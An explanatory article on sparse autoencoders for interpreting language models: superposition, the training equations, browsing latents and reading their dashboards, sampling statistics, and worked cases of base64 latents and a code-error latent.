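# Finding unexpected concepts in a model by reading the top examples of sparse autoencoder latents

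## What a sparse autoencoder latent is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger network as a long list of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers train SAEs mostly on language models. They then browse the latents, often picking them at random, and read the passages of text that activate each one most, to find concepts in the model that nobody thought to look for. In probing, by contrast, the researcher chooses a concept first and trains a classifier to detect it.

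Many of the best-known examples come from two Anthropic studies. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer language model, small enough to study closely. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time.

### Why researchers do not simply read the neurons

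A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers that depends on the token and the text before it. Each position in the list is a neuron, and the number there is the neuron's activation. The whole list is also called an activation, and this is the sense that matters for SAEs. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so each list is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the activation space.

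Trying to interpret such a layer one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in the one-layer model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Inception v1, an older image model, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like these are called "polysemantic", and a reader learns very little from knowing that one of them is active.

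A concept can also be very hard to find by looking at individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues searched the one-layer model for neurons with Arabic script among their top 20 examples. They found only one, and only one of its 20 examples contained Arabic script. But an SAE trained on the same neurons has a latent that is strongly active almost only on Arabic script. This latent's vector combines many neurons, 27 of them with a weight of at least 0.1.

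### Superposition

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out and tested on very small networks. It assumes that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in activation space, meaning a particular mix of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. If the directions can overlap a little, a network can therefore represent more properties than it has neurons.

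The drawback is interference, meaning that activity along one direction looks like faint activity along its neighbours. Interference stays low as long as each property is rare. Korean text and HTTP requests, for example, seldom appear together, so their directions seldom interfere, and the network can filter out the small amount of noise that remains.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a network to compress five synthetic properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When the properties were rare, it fitted in more of them by letting their directions overlap. Across the paper's experiments, the directions settled into regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons.

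It is less certain how far this carries over to real language models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove that it does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. If two properties are stored on two separate neurons and the pair of directions is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both properties, although the directions are still at right angles and do not overlap.

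Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that fires for two contexts.

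According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. Superposition is therefore a working hypothesis. SAEs are designed around it, but an SAE will produce latents whether or not the hypothesis holds for the layer it is trained on.

### The equations

Suppose that each activation really is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. The task is then to learn the stock, and to work out for each activation which directions went into it and in what amounts. This is an old problem called dictionary learning, and an SAE is a cheap approximate method for it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, an OpenAI study, write the standard version in two steps. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes the activity $z$ of every latent:

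$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one latent. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset from the activation, takes the dot product of the result with the row, and adds a bias. The resulting number is high if the activation matches the row well. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent is either off (zero) or active (positive).

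The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_n d_n$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, the vector that the latent adds to the rebuilt activation, and $z_i$ is how much of that vector it adds. The full set of $n$ latents is the dictionary. It usually has many more latents than there are neurons. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, and the largest one in Gao and colleagues' study, trained on GPT-4, has 16 million.

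Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small over billions of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,(z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_n)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, also called the L1 penalty, which increases with total latent activity and so pushes most latents to zero. The researcher sets $\lambda$ to control how much reconstruction accuracy is traded for fewer active latents.

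The SAE could reduce the penalty to almost nothing without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder direction at one, and Templeton and colleagues by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its direction. The penalty also pulls the active latents below their proper values, so Gao and colleagues drop it. They replace ReLU with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so that $k$ controls sparsity directly.

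Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any one token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. That is a good result for so few active latents, but up to 35% of the variance is missing from the reconstructions and can't be found by browsing the latents. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were also useless, because they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

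### An example with two neurons and three latents

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the idea with colours. They represent red, green and blue in a plane by three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

The same arrows can serve as the decoder directions of a tiny SAE. If the encoder also uses them as its rows and every bias is zero, three inputs give the following results.

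| Colours present | Activation | Latents (red, green, blue) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red at strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| red at 2, green at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| all three at 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the first row, the encoder computes 2 for red and −1 for each of the others. ReLU sets the negative values to 0, and the resulting list, (2, 0, 0), reconstructs the activation exactly. The list (3, 1, 1) would do so too, because the three arrows add up to zero, so adding 1 to every value doesn't change the reconstruction. The sparsity penalty favors (2, 0, 0), since with $\lambda$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 for that list and 0.5 for (3, 1, 1).

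The second row shows interference. Green is present, but the red arrow points partly away from it, so the green latent's input is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0 and it doesn't activate. A trained SAE does somewhat better because its encoder rows need not equal its decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues found that training tilts the encoder rows of similar latents apart, which reduces interference. Real layers also have many more dimensions, so their directions can overlap less. The largest overlap between two arrows here is 0.5 in size, while the mathematical minimum for the largest overlap among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions is about 0.04.

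In the third row, the error is zero even though the SAE has missed everything. Shi and colleagues point out that, in this arrangement, three equal strengths produce the same activation as an empty input, so no decoder could tell them apart. Recovery depends on the assumption that inputs with so many active features are rare.

### Latent, direction, concept and label

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately using few latents at a time, but the loss does not require those latents to be meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE that has a separate latent for every possible activation and uses one at a time. It reconstructs every activation perfectly, but each latent represents only a single activation, so the SAE contains nothing of interest. Researchers hope that SAEs of ordinary size will learn meaningful latents, because a large body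 of text involves many concepts while any one passage involves few. In practice they often do, but the loss does not guarantee it.

After training, a latent has an index but no name, so someone has to work out what it responds to. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat this as a separate problem from training the SAE. They also distinguish a number that a network computes from a concept, which is a property of the input that people can state in words. Much of the literature blurs this distinction.

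In the Arabic-script example, the latent is unit 3450 in one particular dictionary. It has an activation, usually zero, on every token. Its decoder direction is a vector of 512 numbers. The concept is the property of being written in Arabic script, which texts had long before language models existed. The label is the phrase "Arabic script", a short description that a person or another model has attached to the latent, and it may be wrong. Latents and concepts need not match one to one. The same dictionary has several latents for Arabic script, and one of them fires on the prefix "al-" where unit 3450 is inactive.

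Many papers call latents "features", a word also used for the properties the model itself represents. Shi and colleagues avoid it for SAE units because researchers are trying to establish whether those units correspond to anything in the model.

Labels vary widely in quality. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label latents from a small open model, then tested how well each label predicted the latent's activity on other text. It reports results for the first five latents in one dictionary, with no selection. Predictions from the label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" had a correlation of 0.55 with the true activity. The label "actions performed by a subject or object" sounds sensible, but its predictions had a correlation of −0.11, so they tended slightly in the wrong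 direction.

### Top-activating examples

Researchers usually label a latent by reading its top-activating examples, which are the inputs in a chosen corpus on which the latent is most active. To find them, they run the corpus through the model and the SAE, record the latent's activity on every token, and sort the tokens by it. They then display the highest-ranking tokens with some surrounding text. For one latent in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, the passages that Templeton and colleagues print from the top 20 all name the Golden Gate Bridge, so the label is fairly obvious. One passage is about a park next to the bridge, another compares a different bridge to it, and a third describes hurrying to see it before sunset.

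Templeton and colleagues look at the top-ranked examples because they take the strongest activations to be the most extreme cases of whatever the latent represents. A latent is off nearly all the time, so they treat that as its normal state and try to explain its activations.

The choice of corpus matters because a latent's top examples can only come from the text it contains. Bricken and colleagues drew their examples from 100 million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text on which they had also trained the one-layer model. They took ten tokens from each document excerpt and displayed four tokens of text on either side. Templeton and colleagues used the Pile without its "books3" portion, together with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Neither is the private data on which Anthropic trained Claude, and the examples include none of the dialogues between a human and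 an assistant that Anthropic used to finetune the model. Templeton and colleagues warn that latents concerned with such dialogue may therefore not show up clearly. The top examples of such a latent would be the closest matches in ordinary web text, and a reader could easily conclude that the latent represents whatever those examples are about.

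## How to browse latents and read their top examples

Bricken and colleagues let outsiders browse latents by publishing a page for every latent in 90 dictionaries, and later public tools copy the layout of those pages. Anyone with a web browser can now browse the latents of several recent open-weight (freely downloadable) models.

### Choosing a dictionary and a layer

Neuronpedia, an open-source website that Johnny Lin created for exploring the insides of AI models, is a convenient place to start. In October 2026 it had SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Allen AI's Olmo 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, along with older models such as GPT-2 small. The site also hosts other tools, so a model can be listed without having an SAE. For example, it lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash but has no SAE release under that name.

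Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, with separate versions for the chat models. Neuronpedia has pages for more than 64 million latents from this suite. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's report on its own SAE suite, also describes SAEs for each layer. For the newer Gemma 4 31B, Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* provides a dictionary of about 131,000 latents at layer 30.

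The choice of layer affects what kind of concept a reader is likely to find. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract concepts there. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in the early layers detect particular input tokens, while many in the last layers promote particular output tokens. A reader looking for more than individual words should therefore probably start in the middle layers.

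Dictionary size also affects what you find. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer model. The smallest, with 512 latents, has one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, and the next size up has many more. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A random sample from a large dictionary therefore includes finer distinctions but also many near-duplicates. Bricken and colleagues suggest using a small dictionary as a summary and a larger one for detail.

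### Removing dead and almost-dead latents

Many latents have no examples to read, because they never activate on a large sample of text. The share of these "dead" latents rose steeply with size across Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries:

| Latents in dictionary | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million |

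The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live latents. A reader who picks latents from it at random, without filtering out the dead ones, would have to open about 286 pages to find 100 that aren't empty.

Other latents activate so rarely that they are hardly more useful than dead ones. In their 4,096-latent dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found 168 dead latents and 292 that activated on fewer than one token in a million. They left out both groups, which made up 11% of the dictionary. They reported informally that almost none of the very rare latents made sense and that these latents seemed to be a by-product of SAE training.

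That cut-off does not suit every dictionary, because a rare latent in a large dictionary may represent a rare concept. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept found once in a billion tokens would get its own latent only in a dictionary with around a billion live latents. Such a latent would fall far below the one-in-a-million cut-off but could still be meaningful.

The size of the corpus also limits which latents you can interpret. For one Gemma 2 dictionary, Neuronpedia takes its examples from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent that is active on one token in a million would have about three examples there, too few to interpret. It makes sense to skip latents with so few examples, and to note the cut-off and how many latents it removed.

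### Drawing at random

Published examples of latents are nearly always among the clearest ones. Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked the latents they studied in detail, which respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew. A computer can recognise each of these from the characters alone, which makes the latents unusually easy to check. Templeton and colleagues likewise chose the Golden Gate Bridge latent and three others for their straightforward interpretations. These examples prove that clear latents exist, but readers can't tell from them how common such latents are.

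Drawing latents at random suits the search for unexpected concepts, because a reader who types in a topic has already decided what to look for. On Neuronpedia, searching a dictionary with sample texts about food, law or programming mostly brings up latents about those topics.

Neuronpedia has a random button on its pages for individual models, but it is easy to keep pressing it until something interesting comes up and then forget the dull latents in between. It is safer to generate a list of random index numbers in advance and read the latent at each one.

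### Reading the dashboard

The page for a latent is its dashboard. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the site, describes most of the following panels.

| Panel | Contents |
|---|---|
| Top activations | The passages on which the latent is most active, with highlighting on the tokens where it fires |
| Activity histogram and density | How often each level of activity occurs, and the share of tokens on which the latent is active at all |
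| Positive and negative logits | The tokens that the latent makes more likely, or less likely, to come next |
| Explanation | A label, usually by a language model, sometimes with a score |
| Similar latents | Latents whose decoder directions are closest to this one |
| Configuration | The layer, the size of the dictionary and the corpus behind the examples |
| Test box | The latent's activity on any text the visitor types in |

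The dashboards that Bricken and colleagues published also underline tokens in the examples to show the effect of removing the latent. Blue means the model predicts the token less well without the latent, and red means it predicts the token better.

It is best to cover the label at first, since it is hard to read the examples with an open mind after seeing someone else's answer. The configuration panel is worth checking early, since the corpus limits what the examples can show and differs between dashboards. For one Gemma 3 chat model, Neuronpedia shows examples from 238,145 prompts in two collections of chat data. (The dictionary in question belongs to a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input.)

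The reader of a latent's top examples looks for what the highlighted tokens have in common, which may be narrower or broader than the subject of the passages. Templeton and colleagues show two latents whose top examples both feature lonely or withdrawn people. One fires on the word "alone", including in song lyrics. The other fires when someone wants to be left alone, even in text without that word, such as "I just need space to think". Someone who only skimmed the passages might give both latents the same label.

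**Weaker examples.** A latent's strongest examples can fit one concept clearly while its weaker ones are less consistent, so the reader needs examples from the whole activation range. Weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, so a plain random sample would contain very few from the middle or upper part of the range. Bricken and colleagues therefore divide the range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals and sample equally from each. Templeton and colleagues do much the same. One of their latents fires strongly on trains, tunnels and bridges, and weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use in a mechanical repair. The label "transport" would miss the repair instructions, but "ways through or across something" might cover both groups.

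**Likelier words.** The logit panel comes from the model's weights and does not depend on the examples. A logit is the score that a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. In its simplest form, the panel takes the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the part of the model that turns its final activation into logits:

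$$s_i = W_U\, d_i$$

The result has one number for every token in the vocabulary. The panel lists the highest and lowest of them.

The tokens a latent promotes can cast doubt on its label. Neuronpedia has a latent from layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B that GPT-4o mini labelled "elements related to web design and data attributes". The tokens it promotes most are closing quotation marks in several styles, including the French », followed by quotation marks with a comma, full stop or semicolon attached. Web code contains many quoted attributes, so the label may describe where the latent usually fires but not what it does. A better first guess would be "inside a quotation that is about to end". The reader could check this by typing ordinary dialogue into the test box to see if the latent fires there too.

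For most latents, the panel is less helpful. Liu and Deng counted the latents that promote a coherent group of tokens, meaning tokens that resemble each other in spelling and in the model's representation and that stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. On average across layers, about 24% of latents did so in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The exact percentages depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers remained when they tried other thresholds. An incoherent word list in an early layer of Llama is therefore normal and is only weak evidence against a label.

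The ten top words can also mislead because they are too few. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, a study of latents in GPT-2 small, describes a latent whose top words all consist of a space and two capital letters. The full distribution of scores shows that it promotes all-capital words of many lengths. Another latent promotes tokens that do not begin with a space, which is very hard to notice from a list of ten. According to the same study, the negative list is usually uninterpretable. The panel also covers only the latent's direct effect on the next token and leaves out its effects through later layers.

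### Writing a guess and recording failures

After reading the panels, the reader writes one sentence saying when the latent is active. The sentence should be specific enough that another example could show it to be wrong. "Formal language" would fit almost any set of legal, academic or business passages, but "the verb that introduces a court's decision" can be tested on the next example. The reader should also list the examples that don't fit, and only then compare the guess with the automated label.

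The reader will not be able to interpret some latents, and the record should include these too, with entries such as "no idea", "two unrelated themes" or "fires on one word for no clear reason". If a reader studies 100 latents and writes down only the 40 that made sense, nobody can later tell whether the success rate was 40% or 100%.

One candidate for the "no idea" column is a latent from layer 17 of Llama 3.1 8B on Neuronpedia. It is active on only 0.005% of tokens, and its automated label is "phrases that describe unexpected or unconventional combinations or pairings". The tokens it promotes include "weise", "ingly", "yet", "hero", "-looking" and "hood", all with weak scores. Someone who has seen the label can make several of these fit, since "yet" and "-looking" might well appear in a description of an odd combination, but without the label they look like a list of fragments. The tokens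 are compatible with the label but only weak evidence for it.

People who work on SAEs know how easy it is to find a theme if you are determined to. Some of them joked about this in a 2024 April Fools' post that pretended to interpret a random selection of latents. They claimed to find Morse code in one latent by matching four levels of activity to dots, dashes and gaps. They widened the context twice for a DNA latent and decided it was for the DNA of brown rats, "japanese variants in particular". They interpreted another latent as criticism of criticism of criticism of effective altruism, and said that GPT-4 had confirmed their reading of a different one.

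The post says at the end that it is a joke, so it is not evidence about real latents. It works as a parody because researchers do change the display, look at more context, narrow a label when an example doesn't fit, and ask a language model for a second opinion. These adjustments are often justified. Bricken and colleagues mention latents that made no sense at first and became clear on closer inspection. But every adjustment gives the reader another chance to find a pattern by accident, so the reader should record how many they made. A label that needed several adjustments should count as a guess until it has predicted the latent's activity on new text.

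### How clear a typical latent is

Bricken and colleagues ran the most careful published small-scale test of this kind of reading. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, blindly scored 412 activity intervals from a random set of 162 latents and neurons, about two and a half for each. The intervals covered the full range of activation strengths evenly, so strong activations did not dominate.

For each one, Jermyn first formed an interpretation from all the intervals and the likelier words, then scored it on five questions:

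| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the highlighted tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the likelier words fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those words don't fit, do their effects differ clearly in size from the effects of the words that do? | 0 or 1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14 rather than 15, because the fourth question applies only when a latent has already lost a point for the words it makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they call this a very subjective judgement.

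The median score was 12 for the latents' intervals and 0 for the neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. Clear latents were therefore typical, at least in this model.

The gap is so large that the small sample is not a major concern. The bigger problems are that the only rater was also an author and that the model had only one layer. Blinding may also have been imperfect, since a unit that fires on many unrelated things is probably a neuron. The sample also left out dead and very rare latents. Finally, a wrong interpretation can still score well on the rubric if it is confident and consistent.

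Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons from a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus wrote a label for each and then used the label to predict activity on text it had not seen. On average, its predictions were significantly more accurate for latents than for neurons. The researchers also looked through 50 latents and 50 neurons themselves and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. They did not publish human scores like Jermyn's, so the numerical comparison depends on how well Claude 3 Opus writes and uses labels.

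### How many latents to read

Reading a random sample of latents is an efficient way to learn what is typical. If 70 of 100 randomly drawn latents are clear, probably between 61% and 79% of the whole dictionary is clear, whether it has ten thousand live latents or ten million.

It is much less efficient for finding something rare. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the live latents would interest the reader. The chance that a random draw of $n$ latents includes at least one of them is

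$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If one latent in 1,000 is interesting, reading 100 gives a $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or 9.5%, chance of finding at least one. Reading 1,000 gives a 63% chance. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 latents, or 100 hours at two minutes each. These figures assume that the reader recognises every interesting latent on sight. A reader who overlooks half of them would need to read about 6,000 for the same 95% chance.

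For a 95% chance of finding at least one interesting latent, a reader needs to check roughly $3/p$ latents, where $p$ is the share that are interesting. A reader who finds none in 100 latents can be 95% confident only that this share is below about 3%. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which has 12 million live latents, there could still be some 350,000 interesting ones. Reading all 12 million at two minutes each would take one person about 200 years of full-time work.

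### Browsing by neighbourhood

Once a random draw has produced one interesting latent, the quickest way to find more is to look at its neighbours. These are the latents whose decoder directions point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

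It equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Neuronpedia's dashboards have a panel that ranks latents by it.

Templeton and colleagues found that closeness in this sense roughly matches closeness in meaning. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, are near the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther away, and those for tourist destinations in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, are farther still. Around a latent for immunology, they found groups of latents for particular diseases, for vaccines and for organs involved in immunity. Farther away, they found a group for legal and social immunity, which a reader looking for medical concepts would probably not have thought to search for.

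A neighbourhood can also include latents from dictionaries of different sizes, if the SAEs were all trained on the same layer. A single "San Francisco" latent in the 1-million-latent dictionary corresponds to two latents in the 4-million dictionary and eleven more specific latents in the 34-million dictionary. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents in this area, while the smallest has no similar latents nearby.

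Some tools map the whole dictionary. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, plotted 16,384 latents from a Gemma model in two dimensions, with similar latents close together, and had a language model name the clusters. Many of the latents turned out to be about programming. A map like this gives a quick impression of what a dictionary covers, though the cluster names have the same weaknesses as any automated label.

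Reading the neighbours of an interesting latent can be much faster than reading latents at random. If one latent in 1,000 is interesting overall but one in 20 is interesting among those neighbours, a reader needs about 60 neighbours for a 95% chance of finding another, compared with about 3,000 random latents. But neighbours tend to resemble what the reader has already found, and because they aren't a random sample, their success rate can't be used to estimate how common interesting latents are in the rest of the dictionary. It makes sense to use random draws to find starting points and estimate what is typical, then explore around the best finds and record those results separately.

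## Discoveries followed from first clue to explanation

### Three latents for base64

Bricken and colleagues found three base64 latents in their 4,096-latent dictionary but only one in their 512-latent dictionary. They list this among the results that looked like bugs. The simplest explanation was that the larger SAE had learned the same thing three times.

Base64 text uses 64 characters (capital and lowercase letters, the ten digits, + and /) and usually looks random to a human reader. The latent in the small dictionary, A/0/45 (model A, dictionary 0, latent 45), seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. Two of the three latents in the larger dictionary follow simple rules, with A/1/2357 firing mostly on letters and A/1/2364 mostly on digits.

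It is less obvious why a model would treat letters and digits differently in a string with no apparent order. The explanation came from the tokens that the two latents promote, which are nearly the same except that the digit latent gives much lower scores to digits. When the digit latent is active, the model predicts that the next token will not be a digit.

Base64 allows one digit to follow another, but the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it, joins neighbouring digits. It cuts "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp". If a token is a lone "8", the next character can't be a digit, because the tokenizer would have put both digits in one token. Ten of the 64 characters are digits, so in a random string the next character is a digit about 16% of the time. After a lone digit, the model can rule that out. The two latents are therefore not duplicates, since they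 lead to different predictions and the difference makes the predictions better.

The third latent, A/1/1544, was harder to explain because it fired on some base64 strings and not on others, with no obvious rule. Joshua Batson, a co-author, wrote in a thread (thebasepoint, 2023) that another co-author, Brian Chen, noticed the latent fired strongly on "ICAg", which is three spaces encoded in base64. The paper gives the clue as the token "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces.

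The decoding is easy to check by hand. A computer stores a space as the eight bits 00100000. Base64 splits three such bytes, 24 bits in all, into four groups of six. Each group is a number from 0 to 63 that stands for one character. The capitals A to Z are 0 to 25, and the lowercase letters start at 26. Three spaces give the following result.

| Six bits | Number | Character |
|---|---|---|
| 001000 | 8 | I |
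| 000010 | 2 | C |
| 000000 | 0 | A |
| 100000 | 32 | g |

Six spaces are therefore encoded as "ICAgICAg". Long runs of spaces are common in indented code and rare in image data or compressed files. This suggested that A/1/1544 responds to base64 that encodes text, particularly ASCII, the standard code for English letters, digits and punctuation.

The researchers tested the idea by decoding the top examples of all three latents. Only those of A/1/1544 contained stretches that decoded to ASCII text. thebasepoint makes the stronger claim that every example on which A/1/1544 fired decoded cleanly, usually to snippets of code.

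A displayed example can begin in the middle of a group of four characters, so the researchers picked the stretch that decoded to the most printable characters. Because of this choice, a short readable stretch is weak evidence that the string encodes text. Only 95 of the 256 possible bytes are printable ASCII, so four random base64 characters decode to three printable ones about 5% of the time. For 24 random characters the chance is about one in 56 million, so a long readable stretch is very strong evidence. The comparison with the other two latents is further evidence that the text wasn't found by chance, because a lenient search would have found text in their examples too.

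The check supports "base64 that encodes text" over "a random subset of base64", but it does not clearly exclude a narrower label such as "base64 containing encoded spaces". Nearly all code contains spaces, so its encoded form would fit both labels. A reader with access to the model could distinguish between these labels by encoding a long text with the spaces removed.

The result also doesn't show that the model decodes base64. Every ASCII byte starts with a zero bit, so in encoded text the first character in each group of four can only be a capital letter or a lowercase letter from a to f. Encoded images have different character statistics, and a small model could pick up on that difference or on common tokens like "ICAg".

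### Feature splitting

The change from one base64 latent to three is a case of feature splitting, in which a latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a "math" latent that splits into "algebra" and "geometry".

Bricken and colleagues traced how several latents for technical writing split into more specific ones in larger dictionaries. The 512-latent dictionary has a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose that promotes general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary has related latents for narrower subjects. One for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory promotes "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".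 Some of the specific latents correspond to a mixture of two or more general ones, so the splits do not form a strict tree.

Splitting also explained another apparent bug. The smallest dictionary has many latents that each fire on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These seemed to make little sense, since the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without using this layer. Larger dictionaries instead have many "P" latents, each for a different context and with different effects on the prediction of the next token. The single latent in the small dictionary roughly combined them all.

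Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an ideal set of latents exists and that a small dictionary merges the ones that are close together. On this view, larger dictionaries would gradually reveal something like the model's true list of concepts. But Dorrell (2026) argues in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that the training loss alone causes latents to split, whether or not the model has such a list.

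Suppose an activation is the sum of a "base64" direction and a "digit" direction, at right angles to each other and each with strength 1. Two general latents can rebuild it with a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. One specific latent pointing halfway between them rebuilds it equally well with an activity of √2 (about 1.41). The specific latent has a lower sparsity penalty, so an SAE with spare latents will tend to learn it.

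Dorrell also proves that in an optimal dictionary no latent fires only when another one does. If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent fires, training will replace the pair with latents that don't overlap. The proof applies to an idealised SAE that has found the best possible activities, but Dorrell also checked about 3,700 latents in pairs in a real SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found none that broke the conditions. So the lack of a general "base64" latent in the larger dictionary is not evidence that the model lacks a general representation of base64.

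Other evidence also suggests that the number of latents depends heavily on the dictionary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents and finds that the number of live latents grows roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The same paper introduces a method that breaks down the model's weights instead of its activations, and this method produced between 6,500 and 7,000 live components however many the researchers allowed.

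The three base64 latents therefore don't show that the model has three base64 concepts. The evidence is stronger for the difference that A/1/1544 led to. An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations alone, so those activations must differ between the strings that turn the latent on and the strings that don't, and anyone with a base64 decoder can check what the first group has in common.

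### A latent for errors in code

The code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was found less accidentally. Templeton and colleagues went looking for latents that are active on computer programs, because a program's correctness can be judged exactly. They gave the model a short Python function that was meant to add two numbers, `left` and `right`, but returned `left + rihgt`. Latent 1M/1013764, from the 1-million-latent dictionary, fired almost continuously on the misspelt variable.

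At that point at least four labels fitted: errors in Python, spelling mistakes, misspelt names in code, and errors in code generally. The researchers distinguished between them using contrast cases, which are inputs where two labels lead to different predictions.

| Input | Does the latent fire? | Label it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and in Scheme, two other programming languages | Yes | "Errors in Python" |
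| "Turn rihgt" in a request for help with walking directions | No | "Spelling mistakes" |
| `1 / 0` in Python | Yes | "Misspelt names in code" |
| A request to repeat a message −1 times | Yes | "Misspelt names in code" |

Contrast cases can show that a label is too narrow or too broad. The latent also fired on errors in C and Scheme, so "errors in Python" was too narrow. "Spelling mistakes" was too broad, because the latent stayed off when the misspelling appeared in walking directions. The walking directions are the most informative input because they keep the misspelling and change the setting. If the researchers had used unrelated English text without a mistake, the latent would presumably have stayed off too, and they would have learned almost nothing.

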